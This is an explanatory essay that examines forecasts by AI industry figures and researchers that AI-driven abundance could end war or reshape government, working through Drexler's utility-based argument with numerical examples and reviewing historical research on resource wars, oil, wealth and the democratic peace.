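# Arguments that advanced AI would end war or transform government, and why such forecasts are hard to test

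## Who says advanced AI could end war or change government, and what exactly do they claim?

Some heads of AI companies, and some researchers who study where the technology is going, argue that advanced AI could remove much of what states fight over and change how people govern themselves. Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the best people. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or "powerful AI", while "superintelligence" usually means something far beyond any human. The argument nearly always depends on AI and robots creating abundance, a very large rise in the goods and services available per person. Some things, such as coastline, would still be scarce even if energy cost almost nothing.

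A situation is zero-sum when one side can gain only what another loses, as when two states claim the same island. Trade between states is usually not zero-sum. Interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of different states, and researchers usually apply the term once there have been at least 1,000 battle deaths. This definition excludes civil wars, so a forecast of "peace" may cover much more than a forecast about interstate war.

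The forecasts also differ in strength. One speaker thinks abundance *will* come, another thinks it *could* reduce conflict, and a third thinks it could do so *if* governments do their part. Others tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the claims.

### Scarcity as a cause of war

The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He explained it at length in an April 2025 interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He argues that if AI helps scientists master fusion, or make near-perfect batteries or superconductors, energy would cost almost nothing. It would then be cheap to remove salt from seawater, which would end water shortages. It would also be cheap to split water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, which would open up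 the asteroids for mining, although Hassabis allows decades for building all that. He argues that when resources are limited, things "ultimately become zero-sum", which is a major source of both conflict and inequality, so removing the limit should ease conflict.

Perrigo objected that somebody would still get rich from the asteroids, and that land is finite. Hassabis then narrowed his claim considerably, saying the world would stop being zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". He said people would probably still want power, and politics would have to deal with that. He called scarcity "a major source of conflict" but "not the only source".

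A much stronger version appeared in the same magazine. Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, a profile that draws on the same conversation, paraphrases Hassabis as saying that global conflicts over scarce resources "will dissipate" and give way to "a new era of peace and abundance". The "will" is in Perrigo's paraphrase. In the transcript Hassabis said "should", and "if we do this right". (Perrigo did not accept even the weaker claim: he wrote that abundance would leave companies and states with the same incentives to amass resources and compete with rivals.)

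Hassabis kept the condition when he spoke to WIRED that June. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him as saying, "If everything goes well, then we should be in an era of radical abundance". He expected this to begin in 2030. In February 2026 he was still forecasting radical abundance after a turbulent transition, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. His estimate for the arrival of advanced AI has moved to the early end of his older range. In April 2025 he put it five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was saying four years or even sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

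Scholars of international relations have taken up the idea more cautiously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant that if AI speeds up growth as much as some expect, "Scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict." In support they cite the technologist Eric Drexler, who thinks that large enough gains would give rivals a reason to cooperate, and against him they cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal's sceptical paper *The mirage of abundance*. Their own paper is mostly about the dangers of an American race with China for advanced AI, which could end with the United States overtaken, trigger a war, or leave humans with no control over the AI. They accept that abundance may reduce conflict but still advise against rushing towards it.

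### Rising incomes, and the end of money

Hassabis's argument is about what there is to fight over, but another concerns how being rich affects people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At the past growth rate of roughly 1% a year, average incomes multiply by about 2.7 over a century. AI and robot labour could then multiply them again, perhaps until each person has thousands of artificial assistants.

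MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons to hope for peace. The first is that rising incomes seem to make war less likely and democracy more likely. To support this, they argue that most people would turn down an even bet to gain or lose the same percentage of their wealth. As people get richer, they will pay a growing share of their wealth to avoid a catastrophic loss, so a rich society should be cautious.

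Their other reason is that leaders who expect abundance might care more about everyone reaching it safely than about their own country's share. If the world economy grew tenfold, a fifth of it would be worth twice as much as the entire economy today. This reasoning could influence governments before any abundance exists, which is unusual among the arguments in this area, but it depends on decision-makers knowing what is coming and believing it.

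MacAskill and Moorhouse don't promise any of this. They warn that a small group could end up with most of the new wealth, or that government regulation could prevent much of it from being created. Their list of challenges for the same decade includes new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that AI makes possible.

Elon Musk made the boldest forecast about abundance in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, predicting that by 2036 AI and robots would produce so many goods and services that money would stop mattering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports his reasoning that people want money for goods and services, so it will have no purpose once machines make more of both than anyone could consume. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that he would modify the prediction, writing that money would stop mattering "only if the politics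 permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reads this as a separate argument more than an agreement, and that seems right. Khosla separates the technology that could make everyone rich from the political will to let it do so, and Musk's reasoning covers only the technology.

This section includes Musk's prediction because it states the premise of the other arguments directly, with a date and almost no conditions, though it is not itself a theory of peace.

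### A dissent from inside the industry

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors, and is about as hopeful as Hassabis on medicine and growth. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has suggested that economies could then grow by 10–20% a year, which would double an economy in roughly four to seven years.

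Peace and governance is one of the five areas he discusses, and there his confidence stops. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature. He sees no strong reason to think that it favours peace or democracy in the same way. A disease doesn't have researchers of its own working to defend it, while a conflict has at least two sides and AI can help either. On this view AI has no built-in tendency towards peace, and people who want peace will have to bring it about by other means. (Amodei's own proposal is a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI.)

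Amodei's view had darkened by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he names four uses of AI that he worries "structurally tend to favor autocracies": fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice. He reasons that a dictator today needs people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas machines need not. He does not think a balance of power between states would solve the problem, because several autocratic blocs could remain at peace with one another while each represses its own people. He saw no natural push towards democracy in 2024, and he now sees several forces working against it, though he also raises a more hopeful thought about its future.

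Most of these speakers have money at stake. Hassabis, Musk and Amodei sell AI, and Khosla invests in technology companies. Amodei gives this as one reason he usually says little about AI's benefits, since AI companies that praise them "can come off like propagandists". The forecasts could still be right, but these financial interests make the speakers' standing poor evidence for them, so each forecast has to be judged on its argument.

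### Four links

Those steps are easier to see when they stand apart. To get from advanced AI to peace or to better government by way of abundance, four things have to happen:

1. AI produces abundance.
2. Enough people and enough countries share in it.
3. People and states then want different things from before.
4. Institutions and states act on those changed wants.

None of the speakers lays the argument out in this form, and none of them defends every link.

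| | AI produces abundance | Enough people share it | People and states want different things | Institutions and states act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2025 | Should, if all goes well | Open question | Yes for resources; probably not for power | Politics must deal with it; he doesn't explain how |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Could | Could, without any guarantee | Yes, because richer people fear losses more | Could, if leaders see the gains coming |
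| Rendall and colleagues, 2026 | Could, though doubts remain | Unstated | Might | Could, but a race may lead to war first |
| Musk, 2026 | Will, by 2036 | Unstated | Only as regards money | Unstated |
| Khosla, 2026 | Could | Only if politics permits | Unstated | The same condition |
| Amodei, 2024–2026 | Could, and fast | The main problem | Doesn't rely on it | Only through deliberate effort |

The first column is full, but the others have gaps. The comparison is partly unfair to the speakers, since a remark in an interview can't have the detail of a paper. But when Perrigo asked how the wealth would get from those who control it to everybody else, Hassabis himself said that he hadn't spent much time on the question and that top economists should. Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, where he expects distribution to replace growth as the central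 economic problem and says the "key challenge" will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

The second link matters for war as well as for fairness. Abundance is an average per person, and that average can be high even if one country has nearly all of it. Its neighbours would then be no better supplied than before and would live next to a far stronger state.

The argument about war depends mostly on link three, where Hassabis also concedes the most. He claims that wants change with respect to resources but concedes that they probably don't with respect to power. His wording also conflates scarcity with zero-sum conflict. Two countries that are both short of something can often gain by trading, while rivalry over which is strongest can persist even when both have plenty of everything. Cheap energy addresses the shortage, but whether it also resolves the rivalry depends on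 what the rivalry was about.

The fourth link gets the least attention. A population may lose any interest in war and still live under a government that starts one. MacAskill and Moorhouse do suggest that AI might help states make commitments they can't break and check that others keep theirs. But an AI negotiator or inspector would be just as useful in a poor world as in a rich one.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. The chance of peace could be higher, because peace could come about in another way. It could also be lower, because all four links could hold while AI made war more likely for reasons unrelated to scarcity, such as the fear of falling behind in a race, which worries Rendall and colleagues.

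### Which wars, and what kind of change in government

"AI could end war" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. The weakest claim is that war becomes rarer. A stronger one is that war ends between great powers, the few states with the largest militaries. The strongest is that all war ends, including civil war. The strongest claim implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Small wars could become much rarer while the risk of war between the United States and China rose, and a single war between those two could kill more people than all the small wars avoided would have.

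MacAskill and Moorhouse make only the weakest claim, that rising incomes make war less likely. Hassabis's claim is harder to rank because it concerns only conflicts over resources. If abundance ended all of those, war would become rarer, but he doesn't say how many wars are really about resources. Rendall and colleagues focus on great powers, and mainly expect a race to raise the risk of war between them. Only Perrigo's "new era of peace" comes close to the strongest claim, and even that sentence began with conflicts over scarce resources. None of these speakers has said in his own words that AI would end war altogether.

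The claims about government also vary in ambition. The more modest ones predict better administration, with the same offices answering to the same voters but working more competently. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, hope that AI advisers will help officials write better regulations and notice which policies to drop.

AI could also change the distribution of power, meaning who can make whom do what, but forecasts disagree about the direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rising incomes to favour democracy, while Amodei fears that AI will free rulers from needing anyone's cooperation. Perrigo raised a similar concern with Hassabis, suggesting that citizens in the West won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that advanced AI might take away both powers. AI could improve how a government is run without spreading power more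 widely, for example by giving an autocracy excellent advisers.

Hassabis suggests the most ambitious kind of change, a new type of regime. "Maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better, I don't know," he told Perrigo, adding that democracy has problems too and that the world will need a new political philosophy. He did not say what the new system would be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei raises nearly the opposite possibility. Just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution, autocracy might become unacceptable to people once powerful AI exists, and democracy, preferably improved by AI, might be the only viable form of government left. He presents this as a stronger position that someone could hold, with the condition "if humanity is to have a good future", so it is closer to a statement of what a good future requires than to a forecast that democracy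 will win.

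## Would abundance take away the reasons to fight?

Hassabis made his claim about scarcity in an interview and did not develop it. Eric Drexler has developed a similar argument. He is a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a research institute, and previously worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He presented the argument in London in 2018 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and published a written version, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, in August 2024. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is the set of futures in which practically everyone gains a great deal.

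He claims that the *prospect* of enormous growth can weaken the incentive to fight over resources, even though dividing any given total is still zero-sum. This works only if decision-makers see the growth coming, as with the similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and he does not claim that abundance would end war.

### Drexler's argument, step by step

Two rivals, A and B, each hold half of a fixed total of 1, which is a plain zero-sum situation.

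If the total now grows by half, to 1.5, both sides can gain at once, which was impossible before. But if A takes 90% of the new total, it has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of the 0.5 that B started with. A still has a lot to gain from greed, and B has good reason to resist. Governments are used to roughly this situation. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the typical rate of world growth, an economy grows by half in about twelve years.

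If the total then grows a thousandfold and A takes 90%, B still gets 100, two hundred times what it had. At 3.5% a year, this much growth would take two centuries, so no government has ever had to plan for it. Drexler thinks AI could bring it within the period that decision-makers plan for.

Drexler next adds diminishing returns, the idea that people value each extra unit of resources less as they get richer. He assumes that utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome, is logarithmic. This means every doubling of resources adds the same utility, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A side that goes from 0.5 to 500 by sharing equally therefore gains almost ten doublings, and going from 500 to 900 would add less than one more.

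The last step in Drexler's argument is that "greed brings risk", as he said in the talk, because a side that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance, and the fight could wreck the growth that all sides were hoping for. He concludes that a secure share matters more than a larger one, and that each side does best by aiming for a division the others will regard as reasonably fair. The sides don't need to agree on exactly what fairness means, since many different divisions would leave all of them far better off.

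### What the numbers show

Drexler makes his case with diagrams. Adding numbers makes it easier to see which parts of it matter.

Two sides hold 0.5 each, and the total is about to grow to 1000. Peace gives each of them 500. One side is certain that it would win a war and end up with 900. With natural logarithms, the prize for winning is

ln 900 − ln 500 = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.588.

The prize would be 0.588 for a total of 1.5 as well, because going from 50% to 90% always multiplies the winner's holdings by 1.8. So abundance alone does not shrink the prize at all. (In a later summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that under logarithmic utility the value of capturing a greater share "diminishes". That is true only in comparison with the value of the growth itself.)

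What changes is how much the winner could lose. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the war destroys the expansion and leaves even the winner with the 0.5 it started with. If the total would have grown to *T*, war stops being worthwhile for the certain winner once

*p* > ln 1.8 / ln(1.8*T*).

The risk of ruin has to exceed 59% to deter the side that is certain to win when the total is 1.5, but only 8% when the total is 1000. The table compares these thresholds with those for linear utility, where each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and square-root utility, which lies between linear and logarithmic.

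| Total after growth | Risk that deters: linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| 10 | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | 45% | 28% | 11% |
| 1000 | 44% | 26% | 8% |

The figure never falls below 44% under linear utility, no matter how large the expansion, so the argument depends heavily on diminishing returns. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reports a similar result for trade. In its toy model, two agents with different values can each invest in what the other cares about, and they gain more from doing so under logarithmic utility than under square-root utility.

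Some evidence suggests that people's wants level off in this way. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites several studies in which life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. But these studies measure the satisfaction of individuals, and a government's desire for a larger share might not level off in the same way.

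Drexler suspects that the logarithm understates his case. He points out that most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. If so, utility flattens faster than the logarithm, and the utility gained by winning shrinks as the total grows. With one standard curve, where utility is −1/*x*, a risk of about 1 in 2,250 deters the certain winner when the total is 1000. Whether the same thousandfold growth does little to prevent a war or makes one clearly not worth the risk therefore depends on the curve.

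The size of the step matters just as much. Drexler states that decision-makers must face "in effect a single-step decision", and the model supports this. A thousandfold expansion is equivalent to about seventeen expansions of 50%. If governments take these one at a time, and a war would endanger only the current one, the risk needed to deter war is 59% at every step. The economies end up just as rich, but the growth never makes war less tempting. This weakens the argument if growth is fast but steady. At the 10–20% a year that Amodei has suggested, an economy would take between 38 and 72 years to grow a thousandfold, which is longer than almost any leader stays in office.

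The effect may also wear off once the growth has arrived. Suppose both sides already hold 500 and the aggressor would lose half of its share in a failed war. A 46% risk of failure is then enough to deter it, the same as if both held 0.5. Under logarithmic utility, people who are a thousand times richer fear losing half of their wealth just as much as before. They have more to fear only if a war could still reduce them to what they had before the growth.

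Rivals with nuclear weapons are already in a similar position. If ruin would leave the winner with 0.05 instead of 0.5, a 20% risk is enough to deter war with no growth at all, and a thousandfold expansion lowers that figure to 6%. Abundance still helps, but it adds much less deterrence where war is already terrifying.

All of this assumes that war would put the expansion at risk. In this model, a side that expected to win quickly, with the power stations and data centres intact, would have no reason to hold back. Drexler answers that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because secret capabilities and the outcome of a fight between AI systems are too uncertain. Doubt about victory does deter war, but in this model abundance doesn't strengthen that deterrent. If the loser keeps 10%, a side with logarithmic utility needs a 73% chance of winning to prefer war, even if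 the war destroys nothing, and that figure is the same however large the total is.

Drexler's conclusion therefore holds if leaders' wants level off, if they expect the growth to come in one large step, and if they believe a war could deprive them of most of it. It also assumes that each side cares only about how much it has itself, and that each can safely keep the share it gets in peace. These last two assumptions are the most doubtful when the sides are states.

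### What growth cannot multiply

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and growth can satisfy these. They feel relative needs only because satisfying such needs puts them above others, and Keynes thought these might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living.

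Economists now usually call something a positional good if its value depends on having more of it than others, as with rank. Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used it differently. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's idea as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without their quality falling. Some are limited for physical reasons, such as paintings by old masters. Others are limited for social reasons, such as undiscovered tourist destinations, which lose their appeal as undiscovered places once everybody finds them. To avoid confusion, Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's class "fixed supply goods". The two classes overlap. First place belongs to both, but access to the sea is in fixed supply and people value it for the sea, not for having more of it than others.

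Hirsch argued that economic growth makes disputes over who gets what more bitter, which counts against the hope that abundance will calm people down. Once growth has met the need for food, clothing and shelter, people turn to things that used to be out of reach, such as leading jobs or a house on the edge of the countryside. Many of these are in fixed supply, so people compete for them by getting further ahead in income or education, which takes more and more effort. Hirsch feared "Hobbesian strife", but he meant conflict over distribution inside rich countries, not war between them.

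Economists who write about AI expect a similar shift. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that who gets what depends on relative prices, so things that AI cannot make cheaper become more expensive relative to everything else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that once abundance meets many needs, people will increasingly pay for status and for proof that a human was involved. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one good in fixed supply, in which everyone can consume a great deal while access to that good stays concentrated among those with the most wealth and property. By the same reasoning, two states that became a thousand times richer could each spend a thousand times more on a disputed coastline.

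Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, uses this to object to the AI forecasts. His paper in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), is subtitled "Why AI Cannot End Scarcity and Implications for AI Risk". It belongs with his wider research on goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, and on the conflicts of interest over who gets them. Among these goods he counts pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. If scarcity includes Hirsch's kind, his conclusion is hard to dispute, because AI can't make more of a good whose supply can't be increased. But people won't necessarily fight over the goods that stay scarce. Inside a country, they compete for houses with money, under laws that courts enforce. States competing for territory have no such court above them, so the objection is more serious for war than for housing.

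Territorial disputes are usually about both things that growth can supply and things that it can't. Drexler said in 2018 that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would "just look absurd". That seems right about the fish and the gas, but the states around that sea also dispute sovereignty over particular islands and control of shipping routes, and cheap energy wouldn't create more of either. Taiwan is similar. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from there. Factories elsewhere could eventually replace the chips, but Beijing would still claim the island if it had no factories. Holy places are the clearest case, since a copy of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem would have no religious value to the Jews and Muslims who revere the original.

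Even so, Drexler's argument applies to some of these disputes. Suppose two sides both revere a hill, and the one that is certain to win a war values the hill as highly as a tenfold increase in its wealth. War would win it the hill but could also ruin it, in which case it would lose both the hill and its share of future growth. If total wealth is about to grow to 1.5 times its current size, the risk of ruin has to exceed 85% to deter that side from fighting. If wealth is about to grow to 1000 times its current size, a 25% risk is enough. The side values the hill as much as before, but growth gives it more to lose by fighting. The calculation doesn't apply to believers who would not give up the hill for any amount of wealth.

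The argument also fails for a government that cares only about rank, meaning its share compared with its rival's. If war destroys the expansion and puts both sides back at 0.5, they are level, as they would have been under peace. This government has lost nothing by its own standards, so no risk of ruin will deter it. Few governments care only about rank, but the more weight a government gives to it, the less the prospect of abundance restrains it.

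Power over other people is an even harder case, because two rulers cannot both have the final say over the same population. Drexler concedes that the value people place on such power "remains problematic". In a footnote, he also grants that the causes of war have become largely independent of the struggle for land in which he thinks war began. He writes that even if competition for resources vanished, its effects "would persist indefinitely".

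Security is a different motive, because a state can want it without wishing to dominate. The worked example assumed that a side choosing peace would keep its 500. If A instead expects B to seize 90% as soon as it can, waiting would leave A with 100. The prize for striking first is then ln 900 − ln 100 ≈ 2.20, almost four times the original, and the risk needed to deter A rises from 8% to 29%. B can reason the same way about A. Neither wants more than half, and both would prefer a deal if they could trust each other to keep it. Drexler accepts this limit in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

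### What optimists can answer

Drexler's first reply is that some wants can be fully satisfied. A person can only eat so much, and somebody who has enough of a thing has little reason to take more from a neighbour. This supports his claim about resources, but it doesn't cover Keynes's relative needs.

A better reply to Tyssedal starts from a point in Tyssedal's own account of Hirsch, that a fixed supply matters little in practice when people have a good substitute. The supply of water in a border river is fixed, but cheap desalination would give both countries another source, as Hassabis hopes. Technology can therefore shorten the list of things worth fighting over, but only by replacing goods that people want for their use. It can't replace a disputed shrine, because people value that particular place.

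Drexler suggests handling competition over status by making everyone richer without changing their ranking. In the 2018 talk he imagined a future in which the billionaires are still on top and build starships, while the poorest people "only have orbital spacecraft". This should reassure those who are ahead and fear that sharing will cost them their place, but it offers much less to a state that is second and wants to be first.

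He also expects goods that people can share without loss, such as software and designs, to make up more of what everyone wants. If one country uses the formula for a medicine, another can use it too. But the owner of a formula can still withhold it, and a state may do so to gain leverage over its neighbours. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* notes that such digital goods need their own rules on public provision or intellectual property.

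The reply on security matters most, because fear can drive even contented states to fight. Drexler wants a way out of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. He argues that AI and advanced manufacturing could let states build defences that are highly effective but plainly useless for attack, so that one side's wealth would no longer endanger the other. States would combine these defences with structured transparency, his term for arrangements that let rivals check for particular threats without exposing all their secrets. But *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* only asserts that such stability is possible and leaves the deeper security questions aside.

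Even a missile shield, which looks purely defensive, could threaten a rival. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI might make one leak-proof, which would cancel the other side's nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence had designed them. A rival that relies on the threat of retaliation would see the shield as preparation for an attack, and might act before it was finished. Drexler does specify that states should coordinate how they deploy these defences, and that each side should be able to verify what the other is building. But they would need a good deal of trust, or very good inspection, before they had the defences meant to protect them from each other.

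## Have richer and better supplied states fought less?

Drexler's model concerns what sensible leaders would do if they saw abundance coming. The past offers a rougher test. If scarcity is a major source of conflict, as Hassabis says, then a good share of wars should have been fought over resources, and well-supplied states should have fought less than others. Decades of data on these two points give the optimists some support on wealth but very little on oil.

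### What states have fought about

In *Peace and War* (1991), the political scientist Kalevi Holsti listed what leaders on each side thought was at stake in 177 wars and armed interventions between 1648 and 1989. Most wars had several stakes, and the mix changed over time.

| Period | Most prominent stakes |
|---|---|
| 1648–1713 | Territory; who inherits a throne |
| 1713–1815 | Territory; commerce and navigation |
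| 1815–1914 | National unification and liberation; borders |
| Between the world wars | Territory; survival of states and regimes; enforcement of treaties |
| 1945–1989 | National liberation or unification, territory, and who governs, in almost equal parts |

Commerce comes closest to what Hassabis has in mind, and it is prominent in only one period. Lists like this involve a lot of judgement, though. Holsti ranks three Russian aims in the Crimean War by importance, but historians could defend a different order. He also includes Germany's takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1938–39, although nobody fired a shot, because Hitler would have fought if anyone had resisted.

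Territory appears throughout, and later datasets confirm its importance. *This Land Is No Longer Your Land* (Poast 2021) cites a review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans, who found that 85% of the deadly military conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. Many of those conflicts were too small to count as wars. For wars alone, the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford puts the share between a quarter and three quarters, depending on how it is measured, which shows how loose the category is. *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* reports that disputes over land are more likely to end in war than disputes over another state's policies, which escalate less often than chance would predict.

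Not all of these were wars over resources, since states have fought over land with little value of its own as well as land with oil or good soil. Poast argues that states want territory mainly to assert influence over others, and that controlling the people who live there takes physical force. But he adds that some states, especially those that depend on extracting resources, still find it profitable to take land.

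Separating these motives requires asking why leaders wanted what they fought for. Lebow tried this in *The Past and Future of War* (2010) for 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power. He used historical sources to decide who started each war and why, and counted 107 motives because some initiators had more than one. Standing, meaning a state's rank in the eyes of others, accounted for 62 of the motives (58%). Security accounted for 19, revenge for 11 and material interest for only 8, while the other 7 fell outside these categories.

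By this count, about one motive in thirteen was the desire for wealth. The true figure could well be higher. Lebow was testing his own theory that standing matters most, and nobody else coded the wars independently, although he tried to favour rival motives in doubtful cases. He also looked only at the states that started wars, while the states they attacked were usually fighting for their security. His dataset leaves out wars between minor powers, and a poor state might have more reason than a great power to fight over a river or a mine.

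The dates of the wars over wealth support the optimists more than their number does. Lebow places most of them in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when European governments believed the world's wealth was finite and one country could grow rich only at another's expense. Once governments saw that trade and investment could benefit both sides, they started fewer wars for gain. This fits Drexler's idea that leaders behave differently when they stop thinking of wealth as a fixed total. But Lebow describes a change in belief that came long before anything like abundance.

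His findings on standing count against Drexler's argument that greed brings risk. A leader who wants honour has to face danger to earn it, so the risk of ruin may not deter him and can even be part of the appeal. In November 1918 Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff wanted a last battle on German soil to uphold the country's honour, though they did not expect to win.

### States with oil

Oil is a good test of the resource argument because it is valuable, countries need it, and which countries have it depends on geology. If states fight over any resource because it is scarce and useful, they should fight over oil.

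In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Caselli, Morelli and Rohner measured how far oilfields lie from national borders. They reasoned that an attacker can more easily seize and hold a field just across the border than one deep inside the other country. They therefore expected conflict to be most likely where one side has oil near the border and the other has none, or has it much further away, because one side then has far more to gain from moving the border. Data since the Second World War fit this prediction. Nobody chose where the oil formed, which makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison of oil producers with other countries, although governments did choose where to look for oil and sometimes where to draw the border. Most of the conflicts in such data are clashes and shows of force, so the study is better evidence about which borders are dangerous than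 about full-scale war.

In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), Emily Meierding examined about a century of fighting between states and concluded that countries have skirmished over oil but have not launched major wars simply to grab it. She argues that invasion can wreck the wells, occupation is expensive, other states may retaliate, and the foreign companies whose money and skill the conqueror needs may stay away. The best candidates for oil wars are Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies in the Second World War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In both cases, she argues, the attackers wanted oil because they thought a hostile United States threatened their survival. Lebow considers the desire for wealth a major reason for the invasion of Kuwait, but even on his reading, wars of this kind have been rare.

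Oil can lead to war even when neither side is fighting to control it. Jeff Colgan found in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010) that states with large oil exports get into military disputes more often than other states, mainly because of those whose leaders took power in a revolution. Such leaders tend to be ambitious and willing to take risks. Oil money pays for their weapons and lets them buy off opposition at home, so they are less likely to lose power if military action abroad fails. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, which fought repeatedly in Chad, is the typical case. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Colgan estimated that between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 had some connection to oil, whether through such governments, disputes over shipping routes or foreign involvement in an oil producer's civil war.

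These results are compatible, and together they suggest that cheap energy would reduce war mainly by making aggressive oil states poorer. If fusion made oil nearly worthless, it would prevent few wars of conquest, because few have been fought for oil. Hassabis hopes instead that states will become peaceful once they have plenty, but Colgan's revolutionary governments had plenty of money and fought more.

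### Wealth, trade and democracy

Richer states are more peaceful in some respects, but states do not become steadily more peaceful as their incomes rise. Charles Boehmer and David Sobek, in *Violent Adolescence* (2005), found that states in the middle of economic development get into more military conflict than either poor or rich ones. Very poor states may have reasons to fight but can't afford to send an army far. Industrialising states can afford it, and they still want land and raw materials. The richest states have the most powerful forces, but their wealth comes largely from services and skills, which conquest does little to increase.

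Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner develop that last point in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* (2011), their attempt to explain why the great powers gave up their empires. They argue that land and minerals come to account for less of a country's wealth, while rising wages make soldiers and occupation more expensive. Eventually, they argue, buying what another country produces becomes cheaper than ruling that country.

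Conquest became a bad investment because people became expensive to employ and land mattered less. This is probably the best historical argument for peace through wealth, but it may not hold with advanced AI, which could reverse both trends. Robots could fight and police an occupied country without wages. If machines also did most of the work, labour would be cheap everywhere, and land and ore would make up a larger share of an economy's value.

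Democracy is a rival to wealth as an explanation for peace between states. Democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, a finding known as the democratic peace, though they have often fought autocracies. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens will hesitate to approve a war that they would have to pay for and fight in. Other accounts credit the habit of settling disputes by compromise, or open politics that make it hard for a democratic leader to bluff.

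Researchers test such ideas on pairs of countries. For each pair in each year, they record whether the two had a military dispute, along with factors such as whether both were democracies, how rich they were and how much they traded. A world of 200 states has 19,900 pairs, so the datasets are large, but they contain few wars. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Why Are There Wars?* notes that in most years only a small percentage of states are at war. Most pairs, such as Paraguay and Latvia, have nothing to fight about and no way of reaching each other. The results therefore depend on a few unusual cases and on how researchers adjust for distance, past conflict and missing data.

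In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke used data for 1950 to 1992 to argue that economics explains most of the peace that others credit to democracy. When he added economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign policy interests to the standard analysis, democracy no longer had a clear effect. He argued that in open markets, investors flee when a leader makes threats, so a leader who threatens anyway shows that he is serious, and rivals can back down before anyone fires. Development made neighbours less likely to fight, but it also gave rich states the means to intervene far from home, so they were more likely to clash with distant countries.

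In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011), Allan Dafoe traced the disappearance of democracy's effect to the way Gartzke had specified his model, and found that the effect returned after corrections. Kosuke Imai and James Lo found in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) that, to explain away the link between democracy and peace, an unmeasured factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. By their calculation, this makes the link at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

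That is strong evidence that the pattern isn't an accident, but it doesn't explain why democracies stay at peace with each other. Peace may also lead to democracy and trade, rather than the reverse. Political Violence at a Glance's *What's So Important About Territorial Disputes in International Relations?* summarises research which found that countries with settled borders trade more with each other and are more likely to both become democracies. If states can hold elections and open their markets more easily once they no longer fear invasion, then peace, trade and democracy would appear together in the data even though peace came first.

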